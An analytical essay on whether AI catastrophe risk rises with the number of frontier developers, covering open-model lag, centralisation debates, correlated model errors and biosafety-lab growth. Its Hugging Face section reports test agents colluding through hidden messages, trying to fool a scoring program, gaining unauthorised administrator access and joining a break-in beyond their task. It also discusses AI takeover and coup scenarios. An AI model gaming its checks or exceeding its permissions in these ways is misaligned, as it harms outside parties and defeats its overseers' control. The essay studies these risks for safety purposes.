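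The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests with secret questions, probably because developers of open-weight models tune them to the public tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, however, the best closed model scored 60 to GLM-5.2's 51.

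There is no clear sign that the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI's average has risen slightly, and the LessWrong post found the smallest gap in January 2025, around the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Semafor reported in August that open-weight models were catching up in cyber skills, but Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of the British range. The true lag may be longer than these figures, since leading companies do not always release their best models.

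These measurements show how soon a capability becomes available to download. The leaders are much closer to one another. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came out within eight weeks in early 2026, and their scores were less than two points apart. Several companies may therefore meet a new hazard at almost the same time, leaving the others little time to learn from the first. For such hazards, another frontier developer could still add nearly a full share of risk.

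### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in mentioned earlier is the best-documented case of a leading developer causing a serious accident. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine its records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

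On 8 July, OpenAI began a round of tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Each was supposed to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some exercises were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

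Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers. But according to their written reasoning, they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim was to find out how the scoring worked. Many took part even though they had noted that the attack was outside their task.

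Many of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and Hugging Face shut the rest out the next day.

This fits the argument about leaders in one important way. OpenAI had not released the main model involved, so no follower could have had this accident with the same model. In a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

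OpenAI may have had some warning. The company later said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that a model had first gained administrator access to some of its internal software on 26 June. The investigators did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so their report does not establish whether the company missed these signs.

One case proves that a leading developer can lose control of its agents before releasing a model, and that the consequences can reach another company, but it is not enough to show that leaders have more accidents than followers. With one event, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same period. There is also no count of similar accidents at smaller developers, and the public might never hear of one that harmed no outsider.

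The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

### What followers may not inherit

News of the break-in reached other developers fairly quickly. OpenAI made its first public statement on 21 July, eight days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. Three days later, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president was avoiding journalists' questions while the company investigated. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI to publish the details so that others could study them.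 OpenAI published a technical report in late August, about six weeks after the attack. If followers were four months behind, they would have about two and a half months to act on the report.

This accident was hard to hide because it had a victim outside the company, but others may stay secret. Even in this case, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators affected how they wrote and edited the report, though they stand by its conclusions. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing about that of GPT-4 in 2023. Rules on reporting accidents might help, but anyone arguing that the risk lies mainly with the leaders cannot assume that companies will disclose their accidents.

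A warning is also much less useful without a remedy. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem. If Epoch AI's lag for cyber skills holds, open-weight models will match the best models of July 2026 by January or February 2027. Their users will know about the danger but may still have no tested way to contain it. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

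Even when a remedy exists, it takes time to reach people. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

Followers may also copy a capability without its safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities immediately and can remove the restrictions its developer built in. It is an open question whether smaller developers are less careful, but arriving late does not force them to use what the leaders have learned. OpenAI could shut down its own agents, but a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in an open-weight model cannot recall the copies. The model of Choi and colleagues depends on the option to withdraw an unsafe system, which an open-weight release removes.

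Some hazards appear only when very many people use a model. Pilz and colleagues point out that developers may miss a dangerous capability until it is already widely available. Choi and colleagues give the example of banks and hospitals that rely on the same few models, so that one flaw could disrupt them all at once. The first developer might never see such a danger in its own tests. But leaders have the most computing power and can run the most copies of their models, so they may encounter some of these hazards first. In the Hugging Face case, the agents achieved things together that the investigators doubt a single agent could have done.

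The argument is weakest for a hazard that nobody knows how to fix. Pilz and colleagues consider a leader that recognises a model as uncontrollable and decides not to use it. As the cost of building a similar model falls, more developers become able to make one, and the chance grows that one of them will build and use it. The leader's caution delays the accident, but prevents it only if someone finds a remedy, or a way to stop the other developers, before they catch up.

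## The case that several developers are safer than one

Some writers accept that each developer can have its own accident but think that having fewer developers would leave the total risk about the same, or even raise it.

The fullest discussion is Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's 2024 Forethought note on merging American AGI projects. They define centralisation as only one project doing pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Under this definition, five companies that each needed a licence for every large training run would still be five projects. Scher, who made the urn argument, counts regulation that strict as centralisation, so part of the disagreement is about what the word means.

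### Racing and security

Davidson and Hadshar agree that a single project would end the race between American companies, but they think the benefit might be modest. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to look for faults in rivals' systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Davidson and Hadshar call this a race to the top, but admit that nobody knows whether it would outweigh the race to the bottom.

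The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might give the United States a bigger lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligent AI. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try harder to steal American models. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would also find it hard to pause. A project shared between governments could avoid this problem, but in 2024 Hadshar thought it very unlikely that the United States and China would agree to one. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines the idea.

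It is also unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with, but it would attract more serious attacks, perhaps sooner. Some weak points depend on the number of people rather than the number of projects. In Hadshar's example, three companies with 100 employees each have 300 in total, while a national project to beat China might have 1,000. One reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. Hadshar thinks one project probably would be more secure, but that it matters more whether security is good enough, and expects that the American government could protect between two and five projects against most state hackers. This is a guess, and the note states that its authors are not security experts.

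They think the overall effect of centralisation is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power. On accidents alone, they claim only that a merger wouldn't significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and acknowledge that a higher figure could change their verdict. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

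### One good apple

Scher assumes in the urn argument that one misaligned system does more harm than aligned systems can undo. In the discussion under the Forethought note, Davidson replied that the opposite is also plausible: "one good apple saves the bunch". One responsible developer could find a method of alignment that works for very capable systems and share it. It could show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI systems that seek power against their developers' wishes. Or it could develop commercially viable safety practices, which would leave its rivals without an excuse for not adopting them. Hadshar added that more projects mean more attempts at alignment.

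Davidson would rather have five projects of which two have solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. Suppose each of N projects independently has a probability q of producing an aligned system. If one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe, the probability of avoiding it is q^N. If one good system is enough to prevent a catastrophe, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)^N. When q is 40%, a single project has a 40% chance of avoiding catastrophe under either assumption. Five projects have a 1% chance under the first assumption and a 92% chance under the second.

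The truth may lie between these extremes. Let d be the chance that the aligned systems prevent a catastrophe when some systems are aligned and others are not. Two projects then avoid catastrophe with probability

q² + 2q(1 − q)d

This is higher than q whenever d is more than 50%, whatever the value of q. With five projects, the threshold for d depends on q. If q is 40%, five projects are safer than one when d is above 43%. If q is 95%, d has to be above 78%, because a single project would probably succeed and four more mostly add chances of failure. The calculation leaves out racing, which could lower q as N grows.

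Davidson thinks the good apple matters far more than the bad one with AI at its 2024 level and for a few years afterwards. But he concedes that this could easily reverse once AI is superhuman, because it might be able to design weapons that end the world. In the formula, d could fall too low for extra projects to help just when an accident would be most dangerous.

Scher accepted that one good developer might save the rest but thought it unlikely without central control, since defence is harder than attack. Scher put the chance of a meaningful change in catastrophic risk at 75% if someone shared an alignment method, 30% if someone produced convincing evidence of danger, and 20% if someone developed good safety practices. Sharing a method would mean giving valuable secrets to competitors, and Scher had seen companies share little safety research that they could use in their products. Evidence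 of danger would help only if somebody acted on it. A government that responded by stopping the other companies would be exercising a form of central control. If the companies stopped voluntarily, they might gain one to three years before others caught up.

Davidson answered that a developer could benefit everyone without sharing its method. It could use its aligned AI to test whether other systems were safe, or win customers by proving that its own was safe. Scher expected fewer than 500 people to be able to check such a proof. Davidson thought customers could rely on a regulator's judgment instead.

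Events in 2025 made Scher more doubtful that customers would demand safety. Several companies released models that lied blatantly, and many people, including Scher, used them anyway because they were so capable. OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, but that was a fault users could see. Customers would see no fault in a system that behaved well in everyday use and badly only when it had a chance to gain power. Davidson agreed that the evidence had moved in this direction, and had also become more worried about racing. Davidson still thought two projects were probably better than one, but now added that two were probably better than six. Five American companies are already among the largest users of computing power, so Davidson's view gives little support to adding another.

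### Noticing and containing a failure

A single project would have no rival to spot its mistakes. Davidson and Hadshar point out that competitors have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, and the same applies to carelessness. But outside researchers can also provide independent scrutiny. OpenAI let some examine its records after the Hugging Face break-in, and a government could require a single project to do the same. The inspectors would need access and enough skill, and skilled inspectors could be hard to find if everyone with experience of such systems worked for the project.

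A stronger reason to want several developers is that they could help contain a failure. Hadshar worries more about a misaligned system with no equal than about misaligned systems in a world that also has powerful aligned ones. If a lone project lost control of its best model, everyone else would have only weaker models for tracking it down or protecting computer networks.

In AXRP's *46* (2025), a podcast episode about people using AI to seize power, Davidson says that a company would find a coup much harder if another company's AI controlled half of the armed forces. That division would also hinder an AI system acting on its own. It would help less if the second system were much less capable than the first or had the same flaw, and it might not help at all if the attacker had a weapon that nobody can defend against.

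The Hugging Face case is some evidence that outsiders can contain an accident, since Hugging Face shut out the last of the agents itself. But the company was the victim of the attack, not a rival frontier developer, so the case is stronger evidence for having capable defenders than for having many developers.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case against restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, and people to stay in control of important decisions. They oppose nonproliferation, which means limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on open-weight models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm from any source.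 Their measures include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, rules on reporting accidents and better defences for vital services.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation mainly because it creates single points of failure. If safety depends on a few companies keeping control of their models, one leak or one failed alignment method could remove that protection, and other defences may be weak because nobody has invested in them. With fewer developers, more users also rely on the same model, and a dominant company could do more damage. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an AI agent that controls almost every consumer device and destroys data on a catastrophic scale. Reducing the number of developers could therefore make accidents less frequent but more severe.

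Narayanan and Kapoor also think regulation can stop races to the bottom. American steamboat and meatpacking companies neglected safety because other people bore much of the cost, until regulation made the companies bear it. Among makers of self-driving cars, Waymo has been cautious and successful. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after the lax safety practices described earlier. But these are only a few companies, and crashes are fairly easy to trace to a car. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media companies have faced less pressure, partly because their harms are hard to trace. A catastrophic AI accident might be easy to trace, but punishing the company afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

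In *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, Frazier (2026) puts more trust in customers. Frazier expects large companies to buy the safer of two equally capable models, which would reward developers for safety. The main historical example is the American telegraph company Western Union, which charged high prices for poor service when it had little competition. This example is a good argument against monopoly but weak evidence about catastrophes. Frazier also concedes that having many frontier developers may make loss of control more likely, and accepts that risk to avoid stagnation.

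Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that promoting competition and releasing open-weight models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend both cautiously and are ready to change course. They accept the danger because they consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, meaning that the true risk may turn out to be zero. Most of their proposals would help however AI develops, and would work with one developer or fifty, so anyone who thinks the risk is substantial can support those without wanting more developers.

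The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay that deals mainly with misuse, develops the argument. Like Toner, the essay argues that restrictions can only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, and it puts the delay at a few months at most. It also admits that governments have done little to build resilience so far. Until governments do more, a few months' delay could still be worth having, and the essay accepts that limiting access to advanced AI may help in the short run.

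### Accidents and abuse of power

Much of the case for several developers concerns people who would deliberately use AI to take power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, compare this with an AI takeover, in which a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself. In an AI-enabled coup, the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. Only the takeover would be an accident. The coup would be an abuse of power, and perfect alignment with the group's wishes would make it easier.

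A single project would make such a coup more likely. It could keep its most capable AI to itself, because it would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. Its leaders could more easily give the AI secret loyalties (hidden biases in their favour), because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case in which AI progress is so rapid that the first project to build AGI becomes a world government in practice. Laws could limit a single project's powers, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that these limits would hold once the project had become very powerful.

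Adding developers can also increase the danger of abuse in some ways. Each new company has leaders who might be tempted to abuse their power, and fierce competition gives them an excuse to skip internal checks. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed single project could be safer against coups than the present situation, in which little constrains the companies, but thought several regulated projects would be better still.

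These considerations can justify having more developers even if that makes accidents more likely. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a figure he called "very made up", and gave a similar figure for AI takeover. Suppose a merger of two projects cut the risk of takeover from 10% to 7% but raised the risk of a coup from 10% to 15%. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the merger would be a mistake, because it would add five percentage points of coup risk and remove only three of takeover risk. If a coup were half as bad as a takeover, the five points would count as 2.5, and the merger would be slightly better than keeping the projects separate.

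Some remedies for concentrated power could directly add to the risk of accidents. To stop the leading project from getting too far ahead, Davidson and Hadshar suggest making it sell other projects copies of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Each buyer would be another organisation that could lose control of a nearly leading model. The two also suggest having a single project do all the pre-training and safety testing while private companies adapt its models and sell access to them, which would leave one developer but many deployers. Another of their proposals keeps several developers but requires each to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would preserve some competition and keep rival systems available, while letting that body stop a dangerous training run.

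## Whether accidents at different developers are independent

The formula for total risk assumes that accidents at different developers are independent. The more alike their AI systems are, the less likely this is to be true, and the more the formula overstates the chance of at least one accident.

### Separate flaws and a shared one

Reliability engineers commonly handle this problem by splitting each component's failure rate into failures of its own and failures from a common cause, an event that disables the whole group. The common-cause share is called the beta factor, β. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share a design, an environment or maintenance.

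Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance of an accident in a year. If their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is 9.6%, as calculated earlier.

Now suppose half of each developer's risk comes from one common cause. There is a 0.5% chance that it causes accidents at all ten, and each developer also has a 0.5% chance of an accident of its own. The chance that none of these eleven events happens in a year is 0.995^11, or 94.6%, so the chance of at least one accident is 5.4%.

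If the common cause accounts for all the risk, either every developer has an accident or none does. The total is then 1%, the same as for a single developer. For any β, the formula is

P = 1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)^N

When p is small, this is close to p[N − β(N − 1)], so each additional developer adds about (1 − β)p to the risk. If β is 0.5, that is roughly half of what the developer would add if accidents were independent.

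| Share of risk from the common cause | At least one accident | Accidents at all ten | Average number of accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | almost 0% | 0.1 |
| Half | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.1 |
| All | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

The average number of accidents is the same in every row, because a common cause only clusters accidents. Whether clustering is good or bad depends on what counts as a disaster. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) explains that correlation helps when a system fails if any one of its parts does, and hurts when it fails only if all of them do.

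### When only the first to arrive matters

An extra developer may also add little risk because someone else would have built superintelligent AI anyway. A reader commenting on Krueger's *marginal risk is bs* gave the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of building superintelligent AI and a 10% chance of making it aligned. In this example, only the first system matters, because an aligned one would prevent any later misaligned one.

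The chance that at least one of the three developers succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system built is misaligned 90% of the time, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.3%. With two developers it is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4%. The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points, compared with 72 for the first and 14.4 for the second, because it can change the outcome only if the other two both fail to build anything, which happens 4% of the time.

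How much each additional developer adds to the risk depends on how likely the others are to succeed. If each developer had only a 5% chance of building such a system, the third would add 4.1 percentage points, nearly as much as the 4.5 from the first. Krueger replied that a developer facing odds as bad as those in the example might not want to go ahead even if it were the only one.

The example assumes that a third developer does not make the other two less careful. The reader acknowledged that the example leaves out a possible agreement to stop, and that agreements are easier to break when there are more parties.

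### Why developers might share a flaw

Krueger doubted independence because developers use similar technology. In *homogeneity vs heterogeneity in ai takeoff scenarios*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes the stronger prediction that competitors will build advanced AI in basically the same way as the first developer to succeed, and will copy its alignment method because that is the easiest and most cautious choice. Aligned and misaligned systems would then be unlikely to exist at the same time. In Scher's urn, the balls would be all good or all bad, so ten draws would be no riskier than one. Davidson's "good apple" would not help, because a world with bad systems would have no good one.

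Several readers disagreed. One expected developers to start from similar algorithms but adapt their systems with different data, which could change whether the systems were aligned. Hubinger thought such adaptation would mostly direct a finished system towards a particular task. Another reader asked whether a second developer might copy what made the first system capable but put less effort into alignment. This objection seems more serious, because a developer can copy a capability without its safeguards.

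Copying can be sensible for each organisation and still harm the group. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to describe many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The comparison is with farmers who all plant one crop and risk losing everything to one disease. In the paper's model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates, and each can use either its own judgment or a more accurate algorithm they share. Under some conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it. When both use it, the second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's second choice and loses the benefit of an independent judgment. The model is about hiring, but AI developers could face a similar problem if they all adopt the best available training method.

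Models could vary more than they do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises research finding that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Ordinary training often doesn't produce this variety unless someone aims for it.

### How similar current models are

There have been too few serious AI accidents to measure how often developers fail together. Researchers have instead tested whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. In a separate comparison of 349 models on harder questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing.

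Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Developers that look separate may therefore share more than outsiders realise.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the models always fail together. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

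n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation. The nine models were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models were worth 3.5 votes, and choosing models from different families did not remove the shared errors.

The correlation between models' errors varies with the task. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model and 0.40 between those of different models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The 0.77 figure may exaggerate how alike the models are, because an unlikely event makes almost every forecaster wrong in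 the same direction. Spiro suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as possible causes.

Developers also use AI models to label training data for other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues warn in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) of shared blind spots as this practice spreads. They found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and Kim and colleagues found the same. Ross, So and colleagues found this trend too in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), in which seven models made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. The average capability of a pair of models predicted how closely their behaviour matched, but coming from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models are a small sample, but the trend suggests that frontier developers' models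 may share more flaws than those of developers in general.

### Shared flaws or hard questions

Two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from Kim and colleagues with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation between models' errors disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

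But this method estimates a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it will look hard, and the method will attribute the errors to difficulty. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing OpenAI's models alone. These models probably have a lot in common, yet they showed almost no excess correlation until other companies' models were included. Kohli instead measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each answer, and found that it explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

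There is a similar dispute about open-ended writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that much of the sameness reported in earlier work came from giving every model the same prompt, though some remained after accounting for this.

The number of separate chances of an accident depends on whether developers tend to fail together, whatever the reason. If aligning a superhuman AI is very hard, ten developers could all fail at it even if they shared no code or data. Software engineers learned this decades ago from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). Twenty-seven versions of a program, written independently to the same specification, failed together far more often than independence would predict. Whether the cause is a hard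 problem or shared components matters mainly for choosing a remedy, since using different components would not make a hard problem easier.

### From test errors to accidents

Ghanem and Al-Bander use a beta-factor model to convert Kohli's result into the share of failures that have a common cause, about 46%. Under engineering standards, the expected share is 0.5% to 5% for electronic systems deliberately designed to differ. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of an accident, a 46% share would make the chance of at least one accident 5.7%, close to the middle row of the table.

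With β at 46%, nine developers have about the same chance of at least one accident as five independent developers would. Kohli's figure of 2.2 votes measures how much information a panel provides, not how much accident risk the nine developers carry.

Even that number is uncertain. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe 46% as the largest common-cause share consistent with the measured correlation, because their model assumes that a shared flaw affects every developer. If shared flaws usually affect only some developers, the same correlation can give a different total. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of that kind, gives about 3.2% for ten developers.

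Catastrophic accidents also differ from wrong answers on a test because they depend on staff, security and management as well as on models, and these other factors can differ widely between companies. In the Hugging Face break-in, the faulty exercises were OpenAI's mistake. Other developers' agents may share the readiness to attack another company, since developers train their agents in similar ways. The common-cause share is therefore probably higher for flaws in training than for mistakes in running a particular test.

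### When the safeguards fail together

Correlated safeguard failures can also raise p within a single developer. Suppose a developer relies on two safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous faults. Both will miss the same fault 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that developers should proceed more cautiously if their safety techniques share failure modes.

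This is a particular concern when developers use AI to check AI. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, after allowing for accuracy. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

Adding more checkers of the same kind does not solve the problem. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, if each system misses 10% of faults and 46% of those misses come from a common cause, about 4.6% of faults go undetected no matter how many similar checkers the developer adds. One fully independent checker would reduce this to 1%. Having several developers helps only if their models are different enough to catch each other's mistakes.

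### Fewer accidents, but larger ones

If a single accident would end civilisation, it is better for accidents to cluster, because more years then pass without one. For smaller accidents, clustering may be worse. Ten accidents in one week could overwhelm governments and companies that would have time to recover and learn if the same ten were spread over several decades. A cluster might also leave no reliable system to help contain the failures.

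Hubinger fears that similar misaligned systems would coordinate easily and wait until they could all act at once. People might then get no warning from a smaller accident. A critic in the same discussion disagreed and put the chance of a major accident coming first at 60%, assuming gradual progress and no solution by then. The Hugging Face case partly supports both views, because the agents worked together but did not wait until they were too powerful to stop.

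Agreement between models can be useful when they are right. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which AI traders gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. But when all the AI traders read commentary claiming that the asset was worth 25% to 30% less than it was, adding more of them made the price less accurate. With only AI traders in the market, the average error was five to seven times the baseline.

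Similarity can give developers more reason to race, as Choi and colleagues found, but it also means that one fix may work for everyone. If the common cause accounts for all the risk, a fix that every developer adopts removes all of it. If it accounts for half, the same fix lowers the yearly chance of at least one accident only from 5.4% to 4.9%, because the ten separate risks remain. The fix still halves the average number of accidents and almost eliminates the chance that all ten developers have one in the same year.

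## High-containment laboratories: growth in number and the record of leaks

There have been too few serious AI accidents to test whether their number rises with the number of developers. Biological laboratories have a longer record of accidents. Hundreds of organisations study pathogens that could cause an epidemic if they escaped, and the number of laboratories equipped for this work has grown quickly since 2001. As it grew, experts warned that each new laboratory would add risk and that inexperienced ones would add the most, and people now say the same about AI developers.

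American guidelines set out four biosafety levels (BSL), and laboratories at the top two count as high-containment. BSL-3 laboratories handle microbes that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease, such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and tuberculosis. BSL-4 laboratories handle the most dangerous microbes, such as the Ebola virus, and there is usually no vaccine or treatment for them. Most people who work at this level wear sealed suits with their own air supply.

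### How fast the number grew

For decades the United States had BSL-4 laboratories at only two sites, the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. Three more opened between 1990 and 2000. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores infected 22 people, killing five, and the government then paid for new laboratories to develop vaccines and treatments. In *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories*, Rhodes (2007), chief technologist at Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 15 BSL-4 laboratories, up from five before the attacks.

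Some of the 15 laboratories had not yet opened. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported only seven in operation in June 2009 and projected 13 once the rest were finished. The debate about the risks of expansion therefore began before most of the new BSL-4 laboratories had opened.

BSL-3 laboratories were far more numerous. An American laboratory must register with the government if it keeps any select agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official list of especially dangerous ones. GAO's figures for organisations registered with the CDC show how quickly this group grew:

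| | 2004 | 2008 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 | 228% |
| Organisations running them | 150 | 242 | 61% |
| People with approved access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | 24% |
| Government inspectors | 25 | 28 | 12% |

How much the risk grew depends on which row of the table best measures exposure. If accidents come mainly from faulty buildings and equipment, the best measure is the number of laboratories, which more than tripled. If they come mainly from people's mistakes, exposure may have grown by only about a quarter, although the third row, which counts people, also includes support staff and those working at lower biosafety levels. Existing organisations probably opened many of the new laboratories, since the average number of laboratories per organisation rose from about three to nearly six.

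Growth in the number of laboratories could make each one more dangerous by leaving inspectors with more laboratories to cover. There were about 17 BSL-3 laboratories for each inspector in 2004 and about 49 in 2008 (last row). The inspectors' programme also had a smaller budget in 2008 than in 2004. GAO found no evaluation of how these changes had affected the quality of inspections.

### Counting laboratories worldwide

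Worldwide counts of BSL-4 laboratories differ a great deal. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* gives 38 in 2010 and 2011. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* counted 59 in 2021 and 69 at the start of 2023. Of those 69 laboratories, 51 were operating, three were under construction and 15 were planned.

The newest count, which Muluneh and colleagues published in the *Journal of Public Health* in 2025, is much higher. According to Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, it included 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries and 3,515 BSL-3 laboratories in 149 countries, nearly half of them in the United States. New construction is unlikely to explain the whole increase from 69 to 110 in about two years. Garbuglia and colleagues also cite a World Health Organization figure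 of 43.

Counts of high-containment laboratories vary partly because people disagree about what one laboratory is. The CDC had two BSL-4 facilities in 2007, but one contained two separate laboratories and the other contained four, so the CDC could count as one, two or six. Some counts also include laboratories that have not yet been built. For 2008, the Federation of American Scientists listed 12 American BSL-4 laboratories, including three under construction and two of uncertain status, while GAO counted five.

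King's College London's counts all indicate that the number of high-containment laboratories is growing. Nine countries announced plans for 12 new BSL-4 laboratories after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and five of these countries had never had one. Most of the planned laboratories are in countries that score relatively low for political stability and effective government. If weak oversight makes accidents more likely, the average risk per laboratory could rise as these open.

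### What the experts told GAO

The experts whom Rhodes consulted said that every high-containment laboratory carries some baseline risk because people make mistakes, and that adding laboratories raises the total risk. They also said that new laboratories with less experience carry more risk than established ones.

The first two claims fit the basic formula. The third would make total risk grow faster than the number of laboratories. If ten new laboratories joined five old ones, and each new one was twice as likely as an old one to have an accident, total risk would rise fivefold while the number of laboratories tripled.

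Rhodes reported expert judgement and gave no accident rates for new and old laboratories. Two years later GAO repeated that expansion raises the total risk, but it dropped the claim about newcomers without explanation and wrote that the relative risk of new and established laboratories "is not known". No federal agency was responsible for finding out whether the total risk grew in proportion to the number of laboratories or at some other rate. None of the 12 agencies GAO surveyed knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had. Laboratories with select agents had to assess their own risks, but nobody combined these assessments into a total.

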